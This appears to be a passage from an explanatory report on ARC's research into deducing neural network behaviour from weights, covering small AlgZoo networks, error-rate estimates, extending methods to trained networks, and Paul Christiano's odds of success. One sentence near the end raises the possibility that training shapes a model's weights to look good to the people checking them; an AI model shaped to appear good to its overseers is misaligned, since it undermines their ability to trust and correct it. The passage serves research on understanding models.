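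One of them has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to pick the smaller. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right, and it relies on an exact identity (worked calculation). One neuron stores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and the other stores $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. The next step subtracts the second from the first, which recovers exactly $x_0$. For a standard Gaussian input, treating the two neurons as independent gives the difference a variance of 0.68 instead of 1. The estimate is 0.32 too low because it omits their covariance of $-0.16$, which is subtracted twice in the variance of a difference.

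The trained version is almost as good. Where its errors occur, the difference between its two logits is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, and the two coefficients match to about 1 part in $2^{11}$. ARC used this to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The deduction took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients elsewhere, and 22 for two near-exact matches. ARC thinks training plausibly had to select for about that many bits, so it considers the network fully understood.

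This analysis checks the network's linear pieces one at a time, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes that it more or less understands this network.

ARC has only partly explained a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what 5 of the network's 16 neurons approximately compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compare the latest number with similar maximums. Most of the other 11 neurons are too densely connected for this kind of analysis, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC has therefore been unable to turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's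 accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network, and says that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough.

Martin Keane, a reader who took up the challenge, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". He also showed that the calculation becomes much simpler if one already knows which neurons are active at each step. But a mechanistic estimate requires deriving these patterns from the weights, and Keane says he does not fully understand the network.

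### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's successful method for wide random networks relies on the weights being random. To extend it to trained networks, ARC suggested in May 2026 updating the estimator's advice at every training step. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction. The result for random networks is part of the base case, because every network starts out random, and updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

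ARC has partly solved one trained case, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer is trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, since the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. It instead approximates the network by a polynomial in the inputs and takes the polynomial's coefficients as advice. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the advice has room for all the coefficients needed, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The output's cumulants are then an infinite sum over combinations of the coefficients. ARC can approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 it was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

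ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, even though neither is trained, because using the same weights at every step makes unexpected structure far more likely.

Language models also depend on facts about text that nobody can deduce from their weights. L10H7, for instance, acts only when a predicted word has already appeared, and how often that happens depends on how people write. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes measuring such facts from samples of text while still deducing the model's response from its weights, because training may have shaped the weights to look good to the people checking them and the data has not been under similar pressure. ARC had done little concrete work on this.

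In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
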